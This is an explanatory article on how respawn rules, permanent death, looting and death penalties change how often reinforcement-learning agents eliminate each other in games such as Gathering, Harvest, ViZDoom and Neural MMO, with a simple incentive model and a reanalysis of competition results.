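# How respawn rules, permanent death and death penalties change whether agents eliminate each other in multi-agent games

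## What can happen to an agent that dies in a multi-agent game?

In a multi-agent game, several players act at the same time in a simulated world, and in many of these games one player can kill another. Researchers call the players agents when they are computer programs that learn by trial and error. The game's designer decides what happens to an agent that dies. It might return two seconds later with nothing lost, or stay out until the game restarts while its killer collects whatever it was carrying. These rules determine how much the victim loses and the killer gains, so they influence how often learning agents attack, hide from or ignore one another.

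Players of shooters count "kills" or "frags", and researchers who adapt shooters often prefer "tags". "Elimination" here means any of these events, in which one agent removes another from play, temporarily or permanently.

### How agents learn in a shared game

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement. At every time step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which the designer has tied to events such as picking up food or staying alive. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the agent's reward.

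"More" here means more over the long run. The quantity that training maximises is the return, the sum of the agent's future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

In this sum, r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number just below 1, and a reward's weight is multiplied by it for each step of delay. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used 0.99 by default in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, as did Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) in *Neural MMO*. At that value, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has less than 1 percent. An agent that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of only 100.

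Agents usually train over many episodes. An episode is one run of the game from start to reset, and it lasts 1,000 steps in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues. The reset brings every dead agent back, so even a permanent death normally lasts only until the episode ends.

In a shared game, each agent usually has its own reward and learns to raise its own return. Leibo and colleagues call such agents self-interested. Their agents are also independent, so each one treats the other player as part of the environment and doesn't reason about what the other is learning. These agents have no built-in aversion to dying or killing, so death affects what they learn only through rewards: those the dead agent misses, those its killer can now collect, and any reward or penalty the designer attaches to the death itself.

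### The rules a designer can vary

An agent that dies may respawn, meaning it returns to play after a wait called the respawn delay. This delay can be zero, or it can be longer than the rest of the episode, in which case the agent is in effect permanently dead. Temporary and permanent removal therefore lie on one scale of delay length.

Where an agent reappears affects how long it is effectively out of play. A player who returns to a distant base has to cross the map before it can contest anything again, and one who returns beside its killer may die again before it can act. Players call exploiting this vulnerability "spawn killing". Designers guard against it with spawn protection, which makes an agent immune to harm for a short time after it enters or returns. Suarez and colleagues included such a period because they thought spawn killing made for uninteresting play.

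Under permanent death, or permadeath, a dead agent does not return in that episode or world, but a new agent may take its place. Without replacement, each elimination leaves fewer rivals for the food, space or prize. With replacement, the population recovers and any room the killer gained soon fills up again.

An agent that dies can also lose its items to other agents. In the small arena Fanti (2023) built for *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, a dead agent's items scatter on the ground around the spot where it died, and any survivor can loot them. If a designer destroyed the items instead, the victim would lose just as much, but the killer would gain nothing.

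The arena also has a safe zone, as in commercial battle royale games. This circular area shrinks and moves during the episode, and agents outside it take small but constant damage. Its radius eventually reaches zero, so no agent can survive indefinitely. Fanti notes that the zone alone does not make agents fight each other; they also need a reward that makes surviving longer worth a fight.

Designers can write death into the reward directly. A kill reward adds a number to an agent's reward when it kills, and a death penalty takes one away when it dies. Both differ from the costs of dying that follow from the rules of play, such as lost time or lost goods. Fanti's reward has four adjustable numbers, which makes the options easy to see:

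reward at one step = r_alive if the agent is alive, or r_dead if it is not, + r_kill × (kills made at this step) + r_death if it died at this step

In the mildest setting, r_alive is 1 and the rest are 0. In the harshest, an agent gets 1 for each step alive, −1 for each step dead, 100 for a kill and −100 for dying. *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020), in which several snakes compete on a grid, uses much sparser rewards. A snake that dies gets −1, and the last one alive gets 1.

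The rule for when an episode ends also affects what an agent gains from a kill. Episodes often end after a set time, but Fanti ended some variants when at most one agent or team was left and others only when everyone was dead. If agents earn only 1 per step alive and the episode runs until all have died, Fanti sees no significant advantage in attacking anyone while the zone is still big enough. The advantage becomes considerable if kills are also rewarded and the episode stops at one survivor.

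### Five games that recur

In Gathering, the smallest of these games, Leibo and colleagues put two agents on a grid with a patch of apples, each worth 1, which grow back some time after they are picked. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits "tag" the rival, removing it from the game for a set number of frames, N_tagged. Tagging earns no reward, so the only motive for it is to have the apples to oneself, and a tagged agent misses out on apples until it returns. The experimenters measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Unlike a raw kill count, this rate accounts for long removals leaving less time to attack.

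*ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) covers two contests, held in 2016 and 2017, in which bots that saw only the screen fought each other in ten-minute deathmatches in Doom, the 1993 first-person shooter. A bot's score was its number of frags, meaning opponents killed minus suicides, so being killed by an opponent did not lower it. In 2016 a dead bot respawned immediately, as far as possible from the other players, and could not be harmed for two seconds. In 2017 it had to wait ten seconds before respawning. Entrants chose their own training rewards, which could differ from the score. One bot, Clyde, was trained with rewards for kills and collected items and a penalty for suicides.

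Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag, a team game, on randomly generated maps in Quake III Arena, another shooter. A player scores by touching the enemy's flag, carrying it home and running into its own flag, which must be at its base at that moment. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A tagged player reappears at its own base after a delay. If it was carrying the flag, the flag drops to the ground, where a teammate can pick it up and carry on, or an opponent can return it to its base by touching it. A tagged player therefore loses time and position, and sometimes a nearly complete capture. The agents' reward weights on thirteen kinds of game event, including tagging an opponent, evolved during training, so the reward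 for a tag was not fixed in advance.

Neural MMO, named after massively multiplayer online games, places many agents in one persistent world. In the version that Suarez and colleagues released in 2019, up to 128 agents enter at the edges of the map, search for food and water, and may fight. An agent's only reward is 1 for each tick (time step) it stays alive. Death is permanent, but the game replaces dead agents by adding one new agent per tick whenever the number alive is below a cap. New agents are immune for their first 15 ticks. Each point of damage moves one unit of food and one of water from the target to the attacker, so an attacker can gain supplies without killing.

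Later versions of Neural MMO have other rules, so what happens to an agent that dies depends on the version. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which 128 agents in 16 teams tried to survive as long as possible on a map of 128 by 128 tiles. From tick 240 a fog closes in by one tile every 16 ticks, and it does more damage the farther an agent is from the safe zone. In the 2023 contest, 128 agents received individual tasks, some of which involved defeating others, and the organisers scored entrants on tasks completed (*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) makes spawning, combat rules and win conditions configurable in a single engine. In its Survival game, every agent earns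 reward per tick up to tick 1,024. In Protect the King, a whole team is out as soon as its leader dies.

*Survival of the Fittest in PlayerUnknown BattleGround* (2019) describes the rules of PUBG, the best-known early example of the commercial battle royale genre. Up to 100 players parachute without equipment onto a map as large as 8 by 8 kilometres, and the last player or team alive wins. Every few minutes the playable area shrinks towards a random location, and anyone caught outside takes damage. Death is normally final for the match, and survivors can usually loot the body. Research versions are far smaller. Fanti's arena holds two or four agents. *ROAR* (2026), a test for AI models that take in images as well as text, pits four agents against each other while a toxic zone spreads inward from the perimeter. The episode ends when only one agent is left.

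| Game | What dying means | What a killer can gain | Safe zone | Ending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Out for N_tagged frames | Apples without a rival | None | 1,000 steps |
| ViZDoom deathmatch | Back at once (2016) or after 10 seconds (2017) | One frag | None | 10 minutes |
| Quake III capture the flag | Back at own base after a delay; a carried flag drops | An enemy out of the way, perhaps a flag saved | None | 5 minutes |
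| Neural MMO, 2019 | Permanent, with replacement | Food and water from each hit | None | None for the world; an agent's return stops at its death |
| Neural MMO, 2022 contest | Permanent | One rival fewer | Fog from tick 240 | Last team standing wins |
| Fanti's arena | Permanent; items drop | Dropped items, and a kill reward in some variants | Shrinks to nothing | One side left, or everyone dead |
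| PUBG | Permanent; items open to looting | Loot and one rival fewer | Shrinks every few minutes | One player or team left |

### Why harsh rules are hard to read

A harsher death penalty does not necessarily make agents more careful, because one rule often sets both the victim's loss and the killer's gain. In Gathering, a longer removal makes the tagged agent miss more apples, but it also gives the agent that tagged it more time alone with the patch. Leibo and colleagues named this parameter "conflict cost", which describes only the victim's loss, and the agents in their experiments learned to be more aggressive where it was high. The ViZDoom organisers hoped for the opposite effect from their ten-second respawn wait, which they introduced to favour survival over "reckless killing" and to limit the frags that bots could collect from weaker opponents. Both expectations may be reasonable for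 their own game. In Gathering, a removed rival is a competitor out of the way, whereas in a deathmatch a dead rival is also a target that nobody can score on until it returns.

Other rules also affect the killer and the victim differently, though less obviously. Replacing a permanently dead agent with a new one does nothing for the dead agent, but it removes much of what the killer would have gained from a smaller population. Ending the episode when only one agent survives can discourage the final kill. If agents earn reward for every step they stay alive and get no bonus for winning, that kill also ends the killer's reward, so in theory the last two agents would do better to leave each other alone.

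## How do the rules set what a kill is worth and what a death costs?

The victim's loss and the killer's gain can differ by a large factor, and the simple algebraic model below illustrates when. The model does not come from a published study, its numbers are invented, and it ignores several things that can reverse its answers.

### A model of one attack

Suppose n agents live off a supply of food that yields r units of reward per step. They share it equally, so each earns r/n per step. If one of them dies, the survivors divide the same supply among n − 1, and each of them gets a raise of

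r/(n − 1) − r/n = r/(n(n − 1)) per step.

The dead agent loses its whole share, r/n per step, which is n − 1 times what each survivor gains.

Now one agent attacks another. With probability p the attack succeeds, with probability q the attacker dies instead, and otherwise nothing happens. A dead agent stays out for D steps and then returns. Attacking also costs the attacker an amount c, mainly the food it fails to collect while it chases and aims. Compared with leaving everyone alone, the attack is worth, on average,

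value of an attack = D·r·( p/(n(n − 1)) − q/n ) − c.

Inside the brackets, p/(n(n − 1)) is the chance of winning the fight times the raise that follows, and q/n is the chance of dying times the share that the attacker would then lose. The delay D multiplies both, so lengthening it raises the stakes of the fight on both sides. Whether that tempts the attacker or deters it depends on the sign of the bracket, which is positive only if

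p > (n − 1)·q.

With two agents, the attacker has to win more often than it loses, but with eight it has to win more than seven times as often as it loses.

The table gives the value of one attack when r = 1, p = 0.6, q = 0.3 and c = 2. With these values, the attacker wins twice as often as it dies, and each attempt uses two steps' worth of the whole supply.

| Agents sharing the supply | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 25 steps | Delay of 100 steps |
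|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | +1.75 | +13 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | −2.27 | −2.67 | −4.68 |

With two agents, attacking becomes worthwhile at a respawn delay of about 13 steps, and more so as the delay grows. With three, the possible gain and loss cancel exactly, leaving a net loss equal to the effort of attacking, whatever the delay. With eight, each extra step of delay makes attacking less worthwhile. The odds in a fight are the same in all three rows, so a designer who tested a longer delay with two agents and then used it with eight would get the opposite incentive.

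In Gathering, a two-agent game, longer removal was associated with more aggression. This fits the first row but only weakly supports the model, because the experiment did not measure p, q or c.

### Why bystanders collect most of the gain

The number of agents matters this much because the killer shares the freed food with the other survivors. A dead agent frees r/n food per step, and the killer receives only 1/(n − 1) of it. With eight agents, six-sevenths of the freed food goes to agents that took no part in the fight.

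Bystanders also gain whichever fighter dies. In the three-agent case, the agent that stays out of the fight gains 1/6 per step while either of the others is gone, and the fight removes one of them with probability 0.9. With a respawn delay of 25 steps, the bystander gains 3.75 on average and the attacker loses 2, so each agent does better if another one attacks.

Economists met the same problem in studying contests, where people can spend effort on winning a prize or on damaging a competitor. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, compared the two kinds of effort in lobbying and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, because harming one rival helps all the others. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, explained that extra work on one's own performance improves one's standing against every rival, whereas sabotage improves it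 only against the victim. Work therefore becomes the better use of effort as the number of rivals grows. For an agent in a game, foraging corresponds to work and attacking to sabotage.

The evidence for this argument is thin, as Chowdhury and Gürtler note. Amegashie's model, which they review, could not be solved in general for many players, though numerical simulations showed no sabotage in large contests. In a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, contest size made no difference. But each act of sabotage reduced the output of all opponents together, so no bystander could benefit and the experiment did not really test the argument.

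Field data go the other way. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, analysed 38 million ratings from 511 weekly online design contests in which entrants could rate one another's work. They identified strategic rating by comparing how the same people rated in weeks when they had entered and weeks when they had not. Sabotage was minor overall, though there was more of it in larger contests, and able contestants were both the main saboteurs and the main victims.

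Their model suggests this is because one contestant can mark down many rivals, and each further rival it marks down adds more to its chance of winning than the one before. Kills have a similar effect. With r = 1, the first kill among eight agents raises each survivor's income by 1/56 per step, while the last kill, when two agents are left, raises the winner's by 1/2. An agent able to clear the whole map would go from 1/8 to 1 per step, and more than half of that rise would come with the final kill. The kills add up only if the dead stay dead long enough, so a short respawn delay prevents this and permanent death without replacement allows it. The sharing argument therefore applies best to a single attack between agents of similar strength, and much less to an agent that can beat everybody.

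I'd still be careful about applying the field result to games. Giving a bad rating takes a moment and carries little risk, but an attacker in a game may die, and in the model that risk is why large numbers discourage attacks so strongly.

### Three-way duels

The same formula applies to games with one prize for the last survivor, with the value of the prize in place of D·r. Among n equally strong agents, each has a 1/n chance of the prize, and a death raises that to 1/(n − 1) for everyone left. Even ignoring the effort of fighting, in a match of 100 equally strong players with nothing to loot, an early attack would improve the attacker's chance of winning only if the attacker won its fights more than 99 times as often as it lost them.

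Real players are not equally strong, and the smallest case in which this matters is the truel, a duel among three. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which one of the remaining players is picked at random, chooses a target and hits it with a fixed probability, the player's accuracy. This repeats until one player is left. If players with accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 percent all fired at random opponents, their chances of winning would be proportional to their accuracies, roughly 43, 35 and 22 percent. But each does better by aiming at the stronger of its two opponents, and when all three do this, their chances become 29, 35 and 36 percent. The least accurate player is now the most likely to win, because the two stronger players aim at each other first.

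This reversal depends on the players' accuracies. Across the whole range that Amengual and Toral examined for this version, the most accurate player is the favourite more often than either of the other two. Its position gets worse in larger groups, because all its opponents aim at it. In Amengual and Toral's simulations with four players, the first player eliminated was usually the most accurate.

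When players take turns in a fixed order, a kill has a further cost, since it passes the next shot to whoever is left. The puzzle solution *Three Way Duel* works this through for accuracies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, with the weakest player firing first:

- If it aims at the perfect shot, it wins 29.4 percent of the time. Should it hit, the middle player gets the first shot in the duel that follows.
- If it aims at the middle player, it wins 24.4 percent of the time. Should it hit, the perfect shot fires next and cannot miss.
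- If it misses on purpose, it wins 32.5 percent of the time. The other two then fight, and it gets the first shot at the survivor.

*Quantum two and three person duels* finds that players in an ordinary (non-quantum) three-person duel are most clearly reluctant to fire when all three are perfect shots, because whoever fires kills one opponent and can then be shot by the other. The analysis assumes that each player prefers to survive with as few others as possible. Agents sharing a fixed supply have this preference, since each earns a third, a half or all of it depending on how many remain. Agents that have enough to eat and get the same reward for being alive however many others survive don't have this preference, so they have even less reason to shoot.

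Most video games have no turns, but a fight usually leaves its winner damaged and out of position, which gives a third agent nearby much the same opportunity as the player who missed on purpose. The formula leaves this out, so it probably overstates the value of attacking in games with more than two agents.

### When the gain and the loss last for different times

So far D has done two jobs, since the killer's extra food and the victim's missed food have lasted equally long. In many games they don't. The killer's gain lasts until some agent fills the vacancy, whether the victim or another. The victim's loss lasts until the victim itself is back. Call the first period G and the second L:

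value of an attack = r·( G·p/(n(n − 1)) − L·q/n ) − c.

With a plain respawn delay, G and L both equal D. Replacement, as in the 2019 version of Neural MMO, pulls them apart.

This example again has two agents with the same odds, and a permanent absence counts as 100 steps. If nobody replaces the dead, G and L are both 100 and an attack is worth +13. If a newcomer arrives after one step, G falls to 1 while L stays at 100, and the attack is worth −16.7, even though death is just as permanent for the victim. In practice G would be somewhat longer than one step, because a newcomer that enters at the edge of the map needs time to reach the killer's food.

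Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar effect in contest theory, from a model by Chen in which a firm considers outsiders as well as its own staff for a promotion. Employees can't sabotage the outsiders, so they gain less by harming a colleague and put more effort into their work.

G can also exceed L. Suppose a victim respawns after 5 steps beside a second patch of food as good as the one it died at, and leaves the killer alone with the original patch for 25 steps. Then G is 25 and L is 5, and the attack is worth 4.75, against 1.75 when both are 25. A quick return at a distant spot is lenient to the victim, but it also makes attacking nearly safe without reducing the attacker's gain, so anyone who wants fewer attacks should be wary of it.

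### Why a long delay and permanent death look alike to a learner

The figure of 100 steps for a permanent absence comes from discounting. An absence of D steps that begins now costs

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(D − 1) = (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ)

steps' worth of reward. This quantity takes the place of D in the formula. However long the absence, it can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

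| Length of absence | Steps' worth at γ = 0.99 | Steps' worth at γ = 0.999 | Value of an attack, two agents, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 22 | 25 | +1.3 |
| 100 steps | 63 | 95 | +7.5 |
| 300 steps | 95 | 259 | +12.3 |
| For ever | 100 | 1,000 | +13.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the respawn delay from 25 steps to 100 nearly triples what an agent stands to lose by dying, while going from 300 steps to permanent death adds only about 5 percent. If an experiment compared these last two settings and found no difference in behaviour, it would show little about permanence, because the agents had hardly any incentive to treat the two differently. With a discount factor of 0.999, going from 300 steps to permanent death multiplies the potential loss almost fourfold.

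When G and L are equal, discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it can't turn a deterrent into an incentive. It can, however, make the gain too small to outweigh the effort of attacking. Suppose there are eight agents and the victim never fights back, so q is 0. Without discounting, an attack increases total reward once the victim stays away for about 187 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, any absence counts for at most 100 steps, so the attack loses reward even if the victim never returns. At 0.999, the attack increases reward if the victim stays away for at least about 207 steps.

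Attacking also takes effort now and brings extra food only later, so it is worth even less to an agent that discounts the future steeply. Consistent with this, when Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor in Gathering, agents that discounted the future less turned to tagging more readily. The researchers thought this was likely because tagging is rewarded only through apples collected afterwards.

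With replacement, G is short and L is long. Discounting leaves the killer's brief gain almost unchanged but limits the loss from dying to at most 100 steps, whether the agent would otherwise have lived for 500 steps or 5,000. Permanent death therefore deters a learner much less than it would deter a player who cared about the whole of its remaining life. Researchers can't always fix this by removing the discount. Suarez and colleagues got good performance without discounting in Neural MMO, but training was less stable.

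The end of the episode shortens an absence in the same way. An agent that dies 50 steps before the reset misses at most 50 steps under any delay rule, so as the end approaches, permanent death becomes a smaller penalty and kills are worth less. With two agents and the numbers above, attacking is no longer worthwhile in roughly the last 14 steps. All these figures assume that training counts the steps a dead agent spends out of play as steps without reward, which not all training code does.

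### What the formula leaves out

**Abundance.** In the model, survivors can eat whatever the dead agent leaves. If each agent can instead gather at most h units per step, a kill only helps a survivor that has spare capacity. Two agents sharing a supply of 1 get 0.5 each. If neither can gather more than 0.5, removing the other gains nothing. If each can gather 0.7, the killer gains 0.2 per step instead of 0.5, while an agent that dies still loses 0.5. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the bracket then becomes slightly negative, and a longer delay now deters killing even with two agents. Leibo and colleagues observed the extreme case, in which apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. Their agents did not learn to tag at all, even those that discounted the future least.

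Killing a rival also makes the attacker safer while the rival is out of play, which the formula doesn't count. Suppose a rival in play has a 1 percent chance per step of killing the agent that is deciding whether to attack. With two agents and a delay of 25 steps, removing the rival spares the attacker a 22 percent chance of losing 12.5 units, or 2.8 on average. Since the attack succeeds 60 percent of the time, this adds about 1.7 to its value, roughly doubling it. The benefit grows faster than the delay, because a longer delay both keeps the rival away for longer and increases the loss from dying.

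Leibo and colleagues separate these motives using two terms from social dilemma theory: greed, the temptation to attack a peaceful rival and take everything, and fear, the danger of staying peaceful while the rival attacks. The formula covers only greed. When they matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other in Gathering, most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both motives push towards attack.

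**Retaliation.** A victim that respawns can attack its killer. Suppose that in the two-agent example a killed rival returns after D steps and attacks its killer once, with the same odds. This lowers the killer's expected reward by a further 0.09·D. The delay above which attacking is worthwhile rises from about 13 steps to about 33, and at a delay of 25 steps, the expected reward of an attack falls from +1.75 to −0.5. Permanent death removes the deterrent of retaliation by the victim.

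According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, people in laboratory contests retaliate against saboteurs, and the prospect of retaliation deters sabotage, but only if victims can identify the saboteur and meet them again. In an experiment by Bolle and colleagues, where players could answer retaliation with more retaliation, destruction risked escalating. Simple learning agents may not be capable of revenge in this sense. In Gathering, an agent's policy chooses actions from the current observation alone, so the agent has no memory of having been tagged. Leibo and colleagues describe something closer to a feud than to deterrence. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, and each gets some time alone with the apples, which an agent that never tags does not. Fighting back against an aggressive opponent therefore earns more reward than never tagging.

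A single value of p and of q can't describe a population whose agents differ in skill. An agent that wins 80 percent of its attacks and dies in 10 percent meets the condition p > (n − 1)·q in groups of up to eight, but an agent that wins 10 percent and dies in 80 percent never meets it. A longer respawn delay would make the first agent attack more often and the second less often, so the average attack rate might hardly change.

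Skill also affects who gets attacked. An agent that forages better takes more than an equal share, so its death frees more food, and an agent that fights better is a larger threat. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that saboteurs mostly target the most able contestants, and that in one experiment players held back early to avoid becoming the leader whom everyone attacks. But if every contestant except one wins a prize, the sensible target is the weakest, since the aim is only to avoid coming last.

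**Learning to fight.** Agents have to learn p and q through practice, and both change as opponents improve. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made Gathering agents more aggressive. They think this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. Learning from a larger store of past experience made agents less aggressive, apparently because dodging improves with experience more than aiming does. The same respawn delay can therefore lead to fighting in one training setup and peace in another, even with the same food, map and number of agents.

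## Does a longer respawn delay make agents attack more or less?

The two cases most relevant to this question suggest opposite answers. Researchers varied the delay in Gathering and measured what the agents learned, and longer removal went with more aggression. The ViZDoom organisers introduced a wait in the hope of reducing aggression, and scores are available from before and after the change.

### Longer removal in Gathering

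Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on versions of Gathering that differed in N_apple, the time an apple takes to grow back, and N_tagged, the time a tagged agent is removed from the game. Training lasted 40 million steps (40,000 episodes).

Each agent learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action from what the agent sees. Early in training, an agent chooses at random among eight actions, one of which is firing the beam, so it fires about once in eight steps and sometimes tags its rival by accident. If it then collects more apples than usual, it raises its estimate of the value of firing at a rival. The share of random actions falls to one in ten during training.

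Agents that trained with scarce apples or long removals ended up firing more often than agents that trained with plentiful apples or short removals. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

Leibo and colleagues link aggression to scarce apples or long removal in their main text, but to the combination of the two in their figure caption. The combined version fits the formula better, because time alone with the apples benefits an agent only if it would otherwise have to compete for them.

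A longer removal gives the tagger more time alone with the apples, and it also increases what a peaceful agent gains by learning to fire back. Suppose that one agent alone can collect all the apples, and that an aggressive agent needs 20 steps on average to tag a rival that never fires back. With a removal time of 25 steps, the peaceful agent is in play for 20 of every 45 steps and shares the apples while it is there, so it gets about 22 percent of them. With a removal time of 100 steps, it gets about 8 percent. If it fires back as well as its rival does, it gets about half in both cases, minus the apples it misses while aiming.

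The measure of aggression, beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play, may exaggerate the trend. If the count included shots fired while the rival was out, a longer respawn delay would raise the rate even if behaviour stayed the same. For example, an agent that takes one random action in ten and otherwise never fires would shoot in about one step out of 80, or 12.5 times in 1,000 steps. Its rate would be 1.6 percent if its rival were in play for 800 of those steps, but 6.2 percent if its rival were in play for only 200.

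This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, and some of the resulting games were prisoner's dilemmas. In those games, the aggressive policy earned more against either kind of opponent, so it was good at taking apples from a rival as well as firing more. But the aggressive policies had trained with scarce apples and long removals, and the peaceful ones with plentiful apples and short removals, so the matches can't show how much of the difference came from the delay.

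### Time-out beams in a larger group

According to the formula, agents in larger groups should have less reason to attack. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied temporary removal in groups of up to twelve in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In their game, which later researchers call Harvest, agents again collect apples worth 1, but an apple grows back only if there are others within two squares. The chance of regrowth per step is 1 percent with one or two apples in that range, 5 percent with three or four, and 10 percent with more. If agents take every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends.

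Agents can fire a "time-out beam" that removes anyone it hits for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, but the target misses 25 steps of harvesting, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

For roughly the first 900 training episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. They then harvested so efficiently that they destroyed the supply in every episode, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, agents learned to tag one another when apples were very scarce, then when apples were less and less scarce, and the total harvest recovered to slightly more than its original level. Tagging left fewer agents in play at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues removed the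 beam from the game, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

After 3,000 episodes, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that didn't, however many of the others used it. The formula would not have predicted this. If twelve agents share one supply equally, a 25-step removal frees about two steps' worth of the supply. The shooter gets one eleventh of that, or about 0.19 steps' worth, which is hardly enough to make aiming worthwhile. The average return of the whole group was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

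Several features of Harvest could explain the gap. An agent competes mainly with those close enough to reach the same patch, so the relevant number of agents may be two or three. The gain from removing a rival can also last longer than the removal. If a rival would have taken the last apple in a patch, removing that rival for 25 steps can preserve the patch for the remaining hundreds of steps of the episode. In the terms of the previous section, G is then much longer than L. Attacking is also easier than in Gathering, because one hit from a wide beam removes an agent, while Gathering requires two hits.

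Another experiment supports the local explanation. Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and harvested there sustainably. It collected more apples than they did while moving over a smaller area. An agent that holds a territory gets most of the apples freed by removing a rival.

None of this shows what a longer delay would do, because every removal lasted 25 steps. A study that varied the length would also need a different measure of conflict. The researchers' "peace" score is the average number of agents in play, which falls when removals last longer even if agents don't attack more often. If each of twelve agents gets tagged four times in 1,000 steps, the score is 10.8 with 25-step removals and 7.2 with 100-step removals.

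The recovery does not always happen. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, rebuilt Harvest for ten agents and trained them with and without a reputation system. Without it, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to roughly 50 as the agents learned to deplete the apples. The agents could use the beam throughout, but their returns did not recover. Wu still repeats the three-phase account, in which the group's harvest survives because agents exclude one another. The two studies differ in their maps and number of agents, among other things, and it's unclear which difference matters.

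Agents in Wu's runs were more peaceful with reputation and earned more than 110 each. An agent lost standing if others saw it fire at an agent in good standing, and its reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to its reward at every step. This is a strong incentive, since an apple is worth only 1. Agents also lost standing by taking the last apples in view, so they may have been more peaceful partly because there were more apples. Wu did not vary the removal time, so attacks can become rarer without a change in the delay.

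### The ten-second wait in ViZDoom

According to *ViZDoom Competitions*, the ten-second wait that replaced immediate respawning in 2017 was meant to favour survival and limit the frags that bots could collect from weaker opponents.

The wait could clearly serve the second aim. In 2016, a returning bot could not be harmed for two seconds, so it could die at most 300 times in a ten-minute match. With the wait added, the maximum falls to 50, assuming the two seconds of protection still applied. The weak bot AbyssII died about 49 times per match in 2016, which was already close to that maximum.

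It is harder to tell whether the wait made bots more careful. The best available comparison is between F1's results in 2016, when it won Track 1, and in 2017, when the organisers entered it again as a baseline. Track 1 entrants knew the map in advance, and rocket launchers were the only weapon. F1 made 597 kills and died 413 times in 2016, and made 179 kills and died 290 times in 2017. At ten seconds per death, it spent about 48 of the 100 minutes of play in 2017 waiting to respawn.

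The published tables allow a fairer comparison, because total deaths in each year equal total kills plus suicides, and the match schedule shows how long the bots played. In 2016 there were nine bots but a match held only eight, so F1 sat out one of the 12 matches.

| Track 1 | F1, 2016 | F1, 2017 | All nine bots, 2016 | All nine bots, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of matches, summed over bots | 110 | 100 | 930 | 900 |
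| Kills | 597 | 179 | 2,836 | 2,062 |
| Deaths, including suicides | 413 | 290 | 4,312 | 2,516 |
| Minutes spent waiting to return | 0 | 48 | 0 | 419 |
| Kills per minute in play | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Seconds in play per death | 16 | 11 | 13 | 11 |

F1's kills fell by 70 percent, but its kills per minute in play fell by only 36 percent. Across all the bots, total kills fell by 27 percent while kills per minute in play rose by 41 percent, and the bots survived for slightly less time after each return. The drop in total kills therefore doesn't show that the wait calmed the game.

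That doesn't show that the wait made them more aggressive either, because much else changed between the two years:

- The opposition was stronger. Two of the 2016 entrants finished with negative scores, and one of these killed itself 727 times. In 2017 the organisers held an elimination round first, and the weakest finalist scored 109 frags.
- All nine bots played in every match in 2017, against seven or eight in 2016.
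- The organisers disabled crouching. A bot called Arnold had crouched constantly in 2016 and died only 217 times in Track 1, about half as often as F1.
- The organisers began counting attacks only in 2017. Kills depend on aim as well as on willingness to attack, and no comparison of attack rates across the two years is possible.

The map was probably not a factor in Track 1, since the published rules of the Visual Doom AI Competition specify the same map file and weapon for 2016 and 2017. In Track 2, where bots fought on maps they had not seen before, the 2017 maps were much smaller. IntelAct, which won that track in 2016, also returned as a baseline. It died 83 times in 120 minutes in 2016 and 247 times in 100 minutes in 2017, while its kills per minute of match time barely changed. Its record looks quite different from F1's, though both faced the same new wait.

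A more basic problem is that F1 learned to play before the wait existed, so its behaviour could not adapt to the new incentive. The change in its results therefore reflects its opponents and its lost time. The new entrants could have trained with the wait, but their builders chose their own training methods, and some of the bots relied partly on handwritten rules. Bots also behaved very differently under the same wait. In Track 1, F1 attacked about 11 times per minute in play, and TBoy about 42 times.

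The rankings slightly support the organisers' hopes. In 2016 F1 won Track 1 although it died almost twice as often as the runner-up. In 2017 the winner, Marvin, died least often. It collected far more medikits and armour than any other bot, and it spent about 36 minutes waiting to respawn, compared with 55 for TBoy. But Arnold2, a successor to Arnold, died 291 times and still finished only three frags behind Marvin because it aimed better.

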